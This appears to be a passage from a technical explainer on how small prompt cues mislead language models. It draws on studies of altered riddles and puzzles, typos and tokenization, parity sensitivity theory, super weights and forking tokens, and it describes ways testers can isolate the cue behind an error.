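A whole text can act as a cue if the model has seen it often enough. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it had a straightforward answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so no trick is needed to explain it.

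In June 2026, they reported results for nine models, each of which answered every question ten times without reasoning mode. They also asked 100 people six questions each. The last column of the table shows how many of the genuine riddles each model could complete almost word for word when given the first 40 percent. All figures are percentages.

| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Riddles completed from memory |
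|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Average of the models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

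People did better on the altered riddles, and the models did better on the genuine ones. In 91 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the trick were still there.

Memorising a riddle helped models solve the original but made them worse at the altered version. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43 percent higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24 percent lower. For a model starting at the average accuracies, accuracy would rise from about 85 to 89 percent on original riddles and fall from about 51 to 44 percent on altered ones.

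This effect is too small to explain the whole gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost only 10 points on the altered versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63. A model can therefore memorize a riddle and still read the altered version correctly. Qwen3.5 397B could recite almost none of the riddles and still lost 23 points, so the general form of a riddle may be enough to make a model look for a trick.

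In *PHANTOM RECALL* (October 2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues found similar errors with logic puzzles. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, changing details so that the familiar solution no longer worked. The best of the six commercial models they tested, OpenAI's o3, solved 60 percent of the variants, and GPT-4o solved 30 percent. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

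One variant asks which of three rooms is safest for a condemned man. The first is on fire, the second holds trained shooters, and the third holds lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are dead. A model still chose the lions, explaining that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. This kind of error is useful to a tester because the false explanation fits the original riddle, which reveals where the answer came from.

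### The same puzzle with different numbers

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked this question with different numbers of brothers and sisters. The answer is always one more than the number of sisters Alice has, so a model that can solve one version should be able to solve them all.

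GPT-4 got almost every attempt right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost none right when she had four sisters and one brother. An earlier version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), counted the answers that models gave over 60 attempts. When Alice had four sisters, the most common answer was four, the number already in the text. Asking the question repeatedly and taking the majority answer would therefore make the error more consistent.

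Control questions showed that most models had the necessary skills. When the researchers asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer and needs the same addition, most models were right nearly every time. They could also work out how many brothers Alice's sister had. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average success rate, even though the puzzle already calls her "she". This suggests that the models already had this information but gave it too little weight.

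Nezhurina and colleagues take the swings between versions as evidence of a general weakness in reasoning. The threshold account is simpler. If the log-odds of "four" and "five" are nearly equal, a small effect from the numbers in the problem can move the success rate from near 0 to near 100 percent. But the researchers didn't measure log-odds, and the versions differ in both the numbers and the order in which they mention brothers and sisters, so the results can't show which difference changes the answer.

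A well-known trap question also becomes less useful as a test over time. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice puzzle, it went from almost no right answers to strong results on all the versions. A new model that solves the Alice puzzle or the car wash question may have seen it in training.

### What reasoning mode changes

Reasoning models do better on these puzzles, but not reliably. On a harder version about cousins, OpenAI's o1-preview was right almost every time, while the smaller o1-mini was almost always wrong. On another version, about circles of colleagues, o1-preview's success rate was below 60 percent with one number and above 80 percent with another. In the 2026 version of the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also had higher averages than ordinary models, but their results still varied strongly from one version of the puzzle to another. These were all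 early reasoning models, and newer ones may well be steadier.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report larger benefits from what they call thinking, with accuracy rising from 30 to 60 percent for ChatGPT, from 48 to 58 percent for Gemini and from 46 to 54 percent for Claude. However, the two scores in each pair match those of different models: GPT-4o and o3 for ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 for Claude. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of reasoning with differences in size, age and training. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, but it also failed 25 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved.

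Fascendini and colleagues left reasoning mode off throughout, so the riddle results don't show how it affects the answers. A model that writes out "he arrived on Sunday and stayed one night" has a good chance of noticing that Monday is the natural result, but it could equally write out the familiar story about the horse. A tester can find out whether reasoning mode helps by running the same model on the same pairs with it on and off.

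### Sentence patterns mistaken for subject matter

A cue can also be a grammatical pattern, meaning the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to connect a subject with such a pattern. They trained OLMo 2 models on pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, and gave each type of relation its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the pattern from training and with one from another subject, for instance by putting a place and its country into the pattern for artistic genres.

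The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion weights, produced the expected name.

| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The antonym row is the most informative because replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, while changing the pattern cut the success rate by more than half. With random words in the usual pattern, the three models gave the expected name only 13 to 24 percent of the time. The paper's more striking opening example, in which a model answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical.

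The experiment makes the sentence pattern unusually important. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences that said only that two things were connected. Apart from the names themselves, the pattern was the main clue to which connection a question was about, so using it would help a model trained on this data. The experiment shows that a sentence pattern can become a cue, but not how often this happens when the words also make the subject clear.

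Shaib and colleagues' tests of finished models are harder to interpret. When they reworded prompts for judging the mood of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 percent with familiar patterns and 36 percent with unfamiliar ones. But they couldn't see its training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it had not. A reworded prompt will usually do better if the original worked than if it failed, whatever the reason for the failure, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the patterns. They call the GPT-4o results speculative, and they tested no reasoning models.

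### Are these just misleading questions?

People don't normally ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. A model that gives the famous answer may have treated the change as a typing error. That guess is reasonable if nearly every text that looks like a riddle is one.

This defence is fair for some of the test questions. One puzzle in Phantom Recall has three ants on the corners of a triangle that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks for the probability that two of them collide. The expected answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. Several models answered three quarters, which is right if each ant picks a direction at random, and one of them gave that reading in its answer. That is a sensible response to a garbled sentence, but the graders counted it as an error. Their instructions were to compare each answer with the official one,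 even if another answer was plausible.

The defence works less well for the riddles. People answered 80.5 percent of the altered versions correctly, so most of them can't have been very confusing. The grading also accepted unexpected answers that fitted the text, including a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday. But people did have one advantage over the models, which saw each question on its own. Each person saw three genuine and three altered riddles in one sitting, which hinted that some had no trick.

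Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if looking for a trick is statistically sensible, the model has still failed to check whether this question needs one. That failure matters more to someone who relies on the answer, because a user with an unusual case gets the answer to the usual one, often without warning. But the two explanations need different fixes, and a tester can try to tell them apart by asking the model to restate the question before answering. If it restates the altered version correctly and still gives the old solution, misreading is an unlikely cause.

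People answer from habit too, and psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar method stops someone from seeing that the problem has changed. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 medical questions to provoke this effect. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52 percent. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

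On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians were wrong, so the questions themselves may have been flawed. Kim and colleagues argue against this because flawed questions should produce inconsistent answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45 percent of the 20 and consistently wrong on 40 percent. This argument is unconvincing because a model that reliably gives the true answer will look consistently wrong if the official answer is wrong.

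So people and models both rely on habit, but it causes them trouble on different questions. In the riddle study, people struggled with the questions that needed a trick, while models struggled with those that didn't. A user who judges a question by how easy it looks may therefore trust the model on the questions it struggles with.

### Identifying the cue

The wrong answers are the best place to start. In the Alice puzzle, they repeat a number from the text, and in the altered riddles, they match the solution to the original riddle. Either pattern suggests a cue to test. The tester then needs prompts that change the cue and the fact separately. For the car wash question, four prompts are enough for a first test, and the table gives the right answer to each.

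| Errand | Car wash 50 metres away | Car wash 10 kilometres away |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | drive | drive |
| Buy a gift card | walk | drive |

The top row changes only the cue. The right answer stays the same, so a model that answers "walk" at 50 metres and "drive" at 10 kilometres is using distance where it shouldn't. The left column changes only the fact. A model that gives the same answer to both errands either gives the fact too little weight or defaults to one answer. The last prompt helps to distinguish these two explanations, because a model that always answers "walk" will get it wrong, while one that uses distance will get it right.

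Testing only two distances can miss the point where the answer switches, so trying several helps, including the most extreme ones that real users are likely to mention. Each prompt needs repeated runs. Even if the answers never change, the log-odds may still be moving, as they were in Qwen3-4B. The tester can read the log-odds directly in an open-weight model. With a commercial model, a weaker cue or a more explicit statement of the fact may bring them close enough to zero for the effect to show in the answers.

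The size of the two effects is harder to compare than their direction. Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip in the car wash question. When they used opposites, "100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the purpose, changing the distance affected GPT-OSS-120B 4.2 times as much as changing the purpose. When they used vaguer phrases, it had only half as much effect. Changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is a much bigger edit than changing it to "not far". A claim that a model relies more on the cue than on the fact therefore means little unless the exact edits are given.

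The tester should also check that the model has the knowledge and skill the question requires. For the Alice puzzle, the questions about the total number of girls served this purpose. For the car wash, the tester could ask separately whether a car has to be present to be washed. If the model gets this wrong, it lacks the knowledge, and the distance may not have contributed to the failure.

If the suspected cue is a familiar text, the tester can give the model the opening of the original and see whether it continues the text word for word. The tester can also keep the logic but disguise the story with new names, a new setting and a different sentence structure. Ismailov and Asanova did a small version of this when they replaced a descriptive function name with a neutral one. If the model solves the disguised problem but fails the recognisable one, familiarity is the likely cause. If it fails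 both, there may be another explanation, such as the problem being too hard.

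## Looking inside the model at broken tokens, single symbols and single weights

Editing prompts can show which cue a model uses, but not how a changed word alters the calculation. If the model's weights are public, researchers can study the calculation by recording the numbers inside the network, replacing some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, and a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into that list. The network computes a score for each token it can draw on, then turns the scores into shares with softmax, the same formula used for next-token probabilities, with $T$ set to 1. The shares add up to 1, so an extra token can gain attention only if the others lose some.

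In an example with invented numbers, three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first one holds the evidence for the answer. That token gets 67 percent of the attention. If a misspelling adds a fourth token with a score of 2, its share falls to 40 percent.

### Misspelled words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that typos harm language models in roughly this way. A common word such as "problem" is usually a single token, but "porblem" may be split into several rare ones. Brittlebench had already shown that typos lower accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models.

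They replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swapped adjacent letters, or added filler such as "um" and "you know". They tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and repeated the test with three sets of random edits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when one word in ten has a typo.

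| Model | Original | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

Filler also makes the prompt longer, but it did little harm. With letters swapped in one word in ten, the damaged words received 10 percent of all attention in Llama 3.1 8B and 31 percent in Qwen3.5 9B, while filler never received more than 2.5 percent. In one problem that the paper examines closely, the fragments received 67 percent of the attention in four of the middle layers, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4.

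However, more diverted attention didn't mean more errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos diverted more attention on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, than on GSM8K, but swapped letters lowered the model's score by 8 points on BoolQ and 28 on GSM8K.

### Is the splitting to blame?

Typos break up a prompt's words and also make the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues padded some prompts with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelled ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 500 GSM8K questions in every condition. In this table, fragmentation is the number of new tokens as a share of the original number of tokens.

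| Condition | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Keyboard typos | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

The experiment only weakly supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that fragmentation causes the errors. They base it on comparing keyboard typos with padding, but the model scored only 2 points lower with the typos, or ten questions out of 500. Swapped letters broke up the words just as much, yet the model got ten more questions right with them than with padding. The experiment also failed to reproduce most of the loss that needed explaining. Swapping letters at the same rate lowered this model's score on the same benchmark by 28 points in the main test, but by only about one point here.

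The paper acknowledges that the swap condition doesn't fit and relies instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 answers, in which fragmentation predicted errors better than added length did. But the analysis pools prompts in which anywhere from 5 to 30 percent of the words have typos, so fragmentation may predict errors partly because it increases with the number of typos.

A cleaner test keeps the spelling and changes only the tokens. The word "cat" normally enters a model as one token, but the same letters can enter as "c" and "at". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split whole prompts at random in this way and ran three models on 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93 percent of its original score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 percent. These tests were mostly in English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization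 across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance for unusual splits varies between languages.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Its score fell 12 points when Zheng and colleagues split the whole prompt into unusual tokens, and 18 to 28 points when Zhu and colleagues put typos in a tenth of the words. The comparison is rough because the prompts and starting scores differed, but it suggests that wrong letters do more harm than unusual tokens.

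Another result from Zhu and colleagues fits this. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K questions containing the kind of character errors that scanning software makes. These errors broke up words more than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell only from 95 to 91 percent, while swapped letters lowered it to 79 percent. The paper suggests that scanning errors leave more familiar pieces. This explanation is plausible, but it means the amount of splitting is a poor predictor of the damage.

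### Putting back the tokens or the attention

Zhu and colleagues then tried to undo the damage inside the network. They ran each model on the correctly spelled question, recorded its attention scores and inserted them into the run on the misspelled one. Separately, they replaced the numbers representing the broken tokens with those of the correct words. They also tried both changes together. Each model answered 100 GSM8K questions with letters swapped in one word in ten. The lower three rows show how much of the lost accuracy came back, and a negative number means accuracy fell further.

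| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to typos | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention restored | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Tokens restored | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both restored | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring the attention alone made every model worse, although for Mistral 7B the difference could be chance. One likely reason is that attention aimed at the right place still picks up the wrong token. Restoring both recovered about half to two-thirds of the loss in three models. It didn't help Qwen3.5 9B, but that model had lost only 14 points, so the estimate is very uncertain.

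The paper concludes that typos damage the tokens and the attention together, and that neither can be repaired alone. The experiment shows that correcting the attention alone does not help. It is weaker evidence that diverted attention caused the errors, because copying attention scores from one text into another could do harm for other reasons. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the correct tokens alone recovered 19 of the 34 points, and adding the correct attention recovered only 5 more.

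The fragments also seem to be useful. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention Llama 3.1 8B gave to unusual tokens, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. The model probably needs the fragments of a misspelled word to work out what the word was.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that do this. They asked models for the word that matches a definition, such as "a young swan" (cygnet), and inserted a letter to change "young" to "youneg". For comparison, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens. They then picked the 0.5 percent of neurons (single units inside a layer) that responded most strongly to the typo.

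Switching off these neurons in Gemma 2 2B lowered its accuracy from 86 to 73 percent on misspelled definitions and from 100 to 84 percent on correctly spelled ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. The neurons, which Tsuji and colleagues call "typo neurons", are evidently just as important for reading correctly spelled words.

### When a typo changes the question

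Which word a typo hits matters more than how much attention the typo attracts. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 GSM8K answers that had been right before letters were swapped. When a swap hit a number, 77 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it did not. In another test, typos in the relevant part of a problem lowered the score by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in an irrelevant sentence.

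The paper's explanation is that a number appears only once and the reader can't work it out from the rest of the text, whereas a misspelled word is usually easy to guess. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which is also a valid number. The edit can then change the correct answer, so a model that correctly solves the problem it received is marked wrong. Some of the apparent damage on GSM8K is therefore a grading error. The 33 percent figure shows that some of the damage is real, but anyone who repeats this test should leave the numbers unchanged.

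### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. They couldn't see inside it, so they only compared its answers. When one word in ten had a keyboard typo, its average accuracy fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
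|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 |

The paper says that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps because an early misreading spreads through the later steps. But the test used only 100 questions per benchmark. If we treat the four average scores as independent, the 95 percent interval for the extra loss runs from about −2 to 12 points. Most of the extra loss comes from HellaSwag. Without that benchmark, it is less than 2 points, and on PIQA reasoning halved the loss. The results give no reason to think that reasoning protects a model from typos, but they don't establish that it increases the damage.

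### Answers that depend on every symbol

How a tokenizer splits text matters more when the question is about the characters themselves. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, and accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

In some tasks, changing any one symbol changes the answer. Take a function $f$ that gives one of two answers for a string $x$ of zeros and ones. Its sensitivity at $x$ is the number of single-symbol changes that alter the answer:

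$$s(f, x) = \text{number of positions } i \text{ where } f(x^{(i)}) \neq f(x)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the string with symbol $i$ changed. Two simple functions show how much sensitivity can differ. Parity asks whether the number of ones is odd or even, and majority asks whether there are more ones than zeros. The string 11010 has three ones, so its parity is odd and its majority is one. These are the five possible changes:

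| New string | Number of ones | Does the parity change? | Does the majority change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01010 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 10010 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 11110 | 4 | yes | no |
| 11000 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 11011 | 4 | yes | no |

The sensitivity at 11010 is therefore 5 for parity and 3 for majority. In the terms used for prompts, all five one-symbol edits are decisive for parity, while three are decisive for majority and the other two are harmless.

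The gap widens as strings get longer. Parity's sensitivity always equals the length $n$, while majority's average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the length. For majority, changing a symbol changes the result only if the other symbols are tied. With five symbols, the other four are tied in 6 of their 16 possible arrangements, so the average sensitivity is 5 × 6/16, or about 1.9. It is about 8 with 101 symbols and about 25 with 1,001.

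### Why parity is hard to learn

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with one layer cannot compute parity and gives a four-layer design that can. But training rarely produces weights that compute parity on long strings.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If each setting of the weights is a point on a landscape and the loss is its height, good settings lie at the bottom of valleys, or minima. A small change to the weights raises the loss much more in a steep valley than in a wide one.

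In simplified terms, parity leads to steep minima because the network's later calculations must magnify tiny differences. Attention takes averages, so changing one symbol in a string of 1,000 moves the average by only 0.001. To compute parity from that average, the network must give one answer at 0.500, the opposite answer at 0.501 and the first answer again at 0.502. If a small change in the weights shifts the average by 0.001, the parity answer becomes wrong for every string, while the majority answer changes only for strings that are almost evenly balanced.

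To state the theorem, let $T_\theta(x)$ be the answer, 1 or −1, that a transformer with weights $\theta$ gives for the string $x$. Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the weights and take the average squared change in the output over all strings of length $n$:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta\,\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

They prove that if the layers are wide enough compared with their number,

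$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\ \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ L_{\rho,n}\ \geq\ \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ \frac{\bar{s}_n}{n} - \varepsilon$$

where $\bar{s}_n$ is the average sensitivity at length $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is a term that becomes tiny in wide networks. For parity, $\bar{s}_n/n$ is 1. So however small the change in the weights, the average squared change in the output is close to 1 or more once the strings are long enough. A model that outputs 0 for every string, halfway between the two answers, would do as well. For majority, $\bar{s}_n/n$ shrinks towards zero, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

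The proof also shows that the slightly changed weights usually compute a less sensitive function. Highly sensitive functions therefore occupy a very small part of the space of possible weights, and training is unlikely to reach them.

Hahn and Rofin checked this on small transformers and strings of 4 to 30 symbols. The minima for parity became steeper as the strings got longer, while those for majority were far less steep and hardly changed. In another experiment, they labelled all 1,024 strings of ten symbols at random and trained models on 128 to 512 of them. The models filled in the missing labels with a less sensitive pattern than the real one.

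### What written steps change

A model can compute parity one step at a time instead of all at once. It reads the string from left to right and writes down the parity so far, using 1 for odd and 0 for even. For 11010, it would write 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the last 1 means the string has an odd number of 1s. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new symbol, so its sensitivity is at most 2 however long the string is.

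Hahn and Rofin prove that writing out the steps works for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the symbols in order. When they trained transformers to write the steps for parity, the minima stayed shallow even for strings of about 300 symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that multiplying numbers and finding a median are also highly sensitive tasks. These results are a good reason to let a model write out its working for exact calculations.

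### Does the theorem apply to ordinary language?

The theorem does not apply directly to chatbots. It is about extremely long strings of zeros and ones, with every string equally likely. It also covers only transformers in which each token can draw on the tokens after it, whereas chatbots generally read from left to right. Hahn and Rofin say that a preference for less sensitive functions need not be a drawback on real data.

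The theory also doesn't explain why a model overlooks a single "not". A question with one decisive word depends strongly on that word, but its sensitivity doesn't keep growing as the text gets longer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that a function of only $k$ symbols has an average sensitivity of at most $k$, so it isn't hard by the theory's standard. A long chain of negations would be more like parity, because each extra "not" reverses the meaning, but people rarely write them.

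Predictions about very long inputs may not hold for inputs of practical length. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) extends the theory and predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn to report the first symbol of a string. Yet Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned this task well.

Not every failure on short strings supports the theorem, either. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to give the parity of short strings without writing any steps. The model was right on all 30 strings of up to four symbols but said that 11000 has an odd number of ones. It also gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Both tasks are highly sensitive, but a theorem about the limit of infinite length can't explain an error on five symbols. The tokenizer may have contributed by grouping several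 digits into one token.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes a failure that sensitivity probably doesn't explain, even though the correct answer depends on a single token. The model sees a map of several paths from the same starting point, is told where one of them ends, and has to write out that path. With ordinary training, small models did no better than guessing which path to take. They could learn small versions of the task when Frydenlund hid some of the earlier tokens during training, because this stopped them from copying each step from the one before. Frydenlund had suspected that sensitivity to the one decisive token made the task hard, but found little evidence for it.

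### Removing a single weight

Some models also depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one in Llama-7B, an early model with about seven billion weights. They looked for unusually large activations, traced them to the weight responsible and set it to zero. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks and the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

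| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ tokens that actually come next,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

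A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 18 percent would have a perplexity of 5.67. For a perplexity of 1,211, that probability is less than 0.1 percent. The accuracy of 35.1 percent is slightly above the 29 percent or so expected from guessing.

The damaged model can no longer write fluently. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) gives an example where the intact model names mustard as its favourite condiment and the damaged one prints unrelated symbols. Yu and colleagues also tested which word the models predicted after "Summer is hot. Winter is". The original model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely word was "the", at 9 percent.

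The weight normally produces one huge activation in an early layer, which passes unchanged through the rest of the network and makes words such as "the" less likely. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose from 35 to 50 percent, so losing the activation accounts for less than half of the damage. Small changes to the weight do much less harm than removing it, and a moderate increase even improved accuracy very slightly. At least with respect to this weight, then, the model is not in the kind of steep minimum that Hahn and Rofin describe.

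### Do other models have such weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five, they removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, between one and six per model, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold. In the other five, they chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but Yu and colleagues had already found that the super weight isn't always the largest, so the search may have missed it in those five models.

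Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Wesel set the suspected super weights to zero in several of these models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently. Those weights in Qwen3-MoE were in the same three subnetworks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Wesel suggests that the other models spread the work more evenly, but didn't test this explanation.

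*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single channel from LLaDA-8B, a model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right, makes it repeat itself endlessly. A channel is one position in every token's list of activations, so this weak point is larger than one weight. Removing the corresponding channel from Llama 3.1 8B reduces accuracy only slightly.

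### A damaged weight or a changed word?

None of these experiments changed a word in the prompt, so they don't explain why a model gives a different answer when "couch" becomes "lamp". A missing weight affects every prompt. Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 texts, and the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time. So a model that writes normally but gets one version of a minimal pair wrong probably hasn't lost a super weight.

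The distinction matters to people who run compressed copies of open-weight models. Compression usually rounds the weights, and Yu and colleagues found that it did less harm when they kept the super weight at its original precision. If a compressed copy fails a test, the tester should run the same unedited prompts on the original model. If only the copy gets them wrong, compression is the likely cause.

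Multiple-choice questions alone may not reveal such damage. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but it still answered 60.5 percent of a set of school science questions correctly, down from 73.3 percent. The test only compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so the model never had to write a sentence. The tester should also ask for a few paragraphs of ordinary text and read them.

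## Checking long outputs for a wrong word that carries forward

Reading a few paragraphs is enough to spot a badly damaged model, but even an undamaged one can write a fluent page that is wrong from the first sentence. A model's own words become input for everything it writes next. Once it has written a wrong name or number, the most probable continuation is usually consistent with that error, so the text stays coherent even though its content is wrong.

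*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5, a much older model. The model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer was Robin Tunney, and she was the most common answer when the researchers sampled many responses from the start. But in the response they studied, the 34th token was "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". From that token on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The next step of the reasoning put her in a film she wasn't in.

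The model's confidence was about 40 percent at the first token and nearly 100 percent at the last. Confidence measured at the end of a long answer can therefore mislead, because it mostly shows that the ending fits what came before.

### Stop, substitute and resample

Bigelow and colleagues looked for such words in four steps:

1. Generate one answer with greedy decoding and record the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position.
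2. Stop at each position in turn and substitute every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent.
3. Let the model finish the text 30 times after each alternative, and 30 times after the original token.
4. Extract the final answers and compare how often each one occurs.

A forking token is one whose replacement greatly changes the distribution of final answers. Let $o_{t,w}$ be that distribution after token $w$ at position $t$. Before the model picks a token, the distribution is the average over the possible choices, weighted by their probabilities:

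$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

In an invented example, a model picks "Mia" as the next token with probability 0.6 and "Robin" with probability 0.4. It goes on to give the answer Mia Sara 90 percent of the time after "Mia" and 10 percent of the time after "Robin". Before the choice, the chance of that answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent. Afterwards it is either 90 or 10 percent, so this token is a fork. If the choice were between "actress" and "performer", the chance would probably stay near 58 percent whichever the model picked.

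The researchers used two measures. One looks for a sudden change in $o_t$ along the answer the model actually gave. The other, called survival, is the chance that sampling would get through the whole answer without picking an alternative that greatly changes the outcome. If $h_t$ is the total probability of such alternatives at position $t$, survival is

$$S = \prod_t (1-h_t)$$

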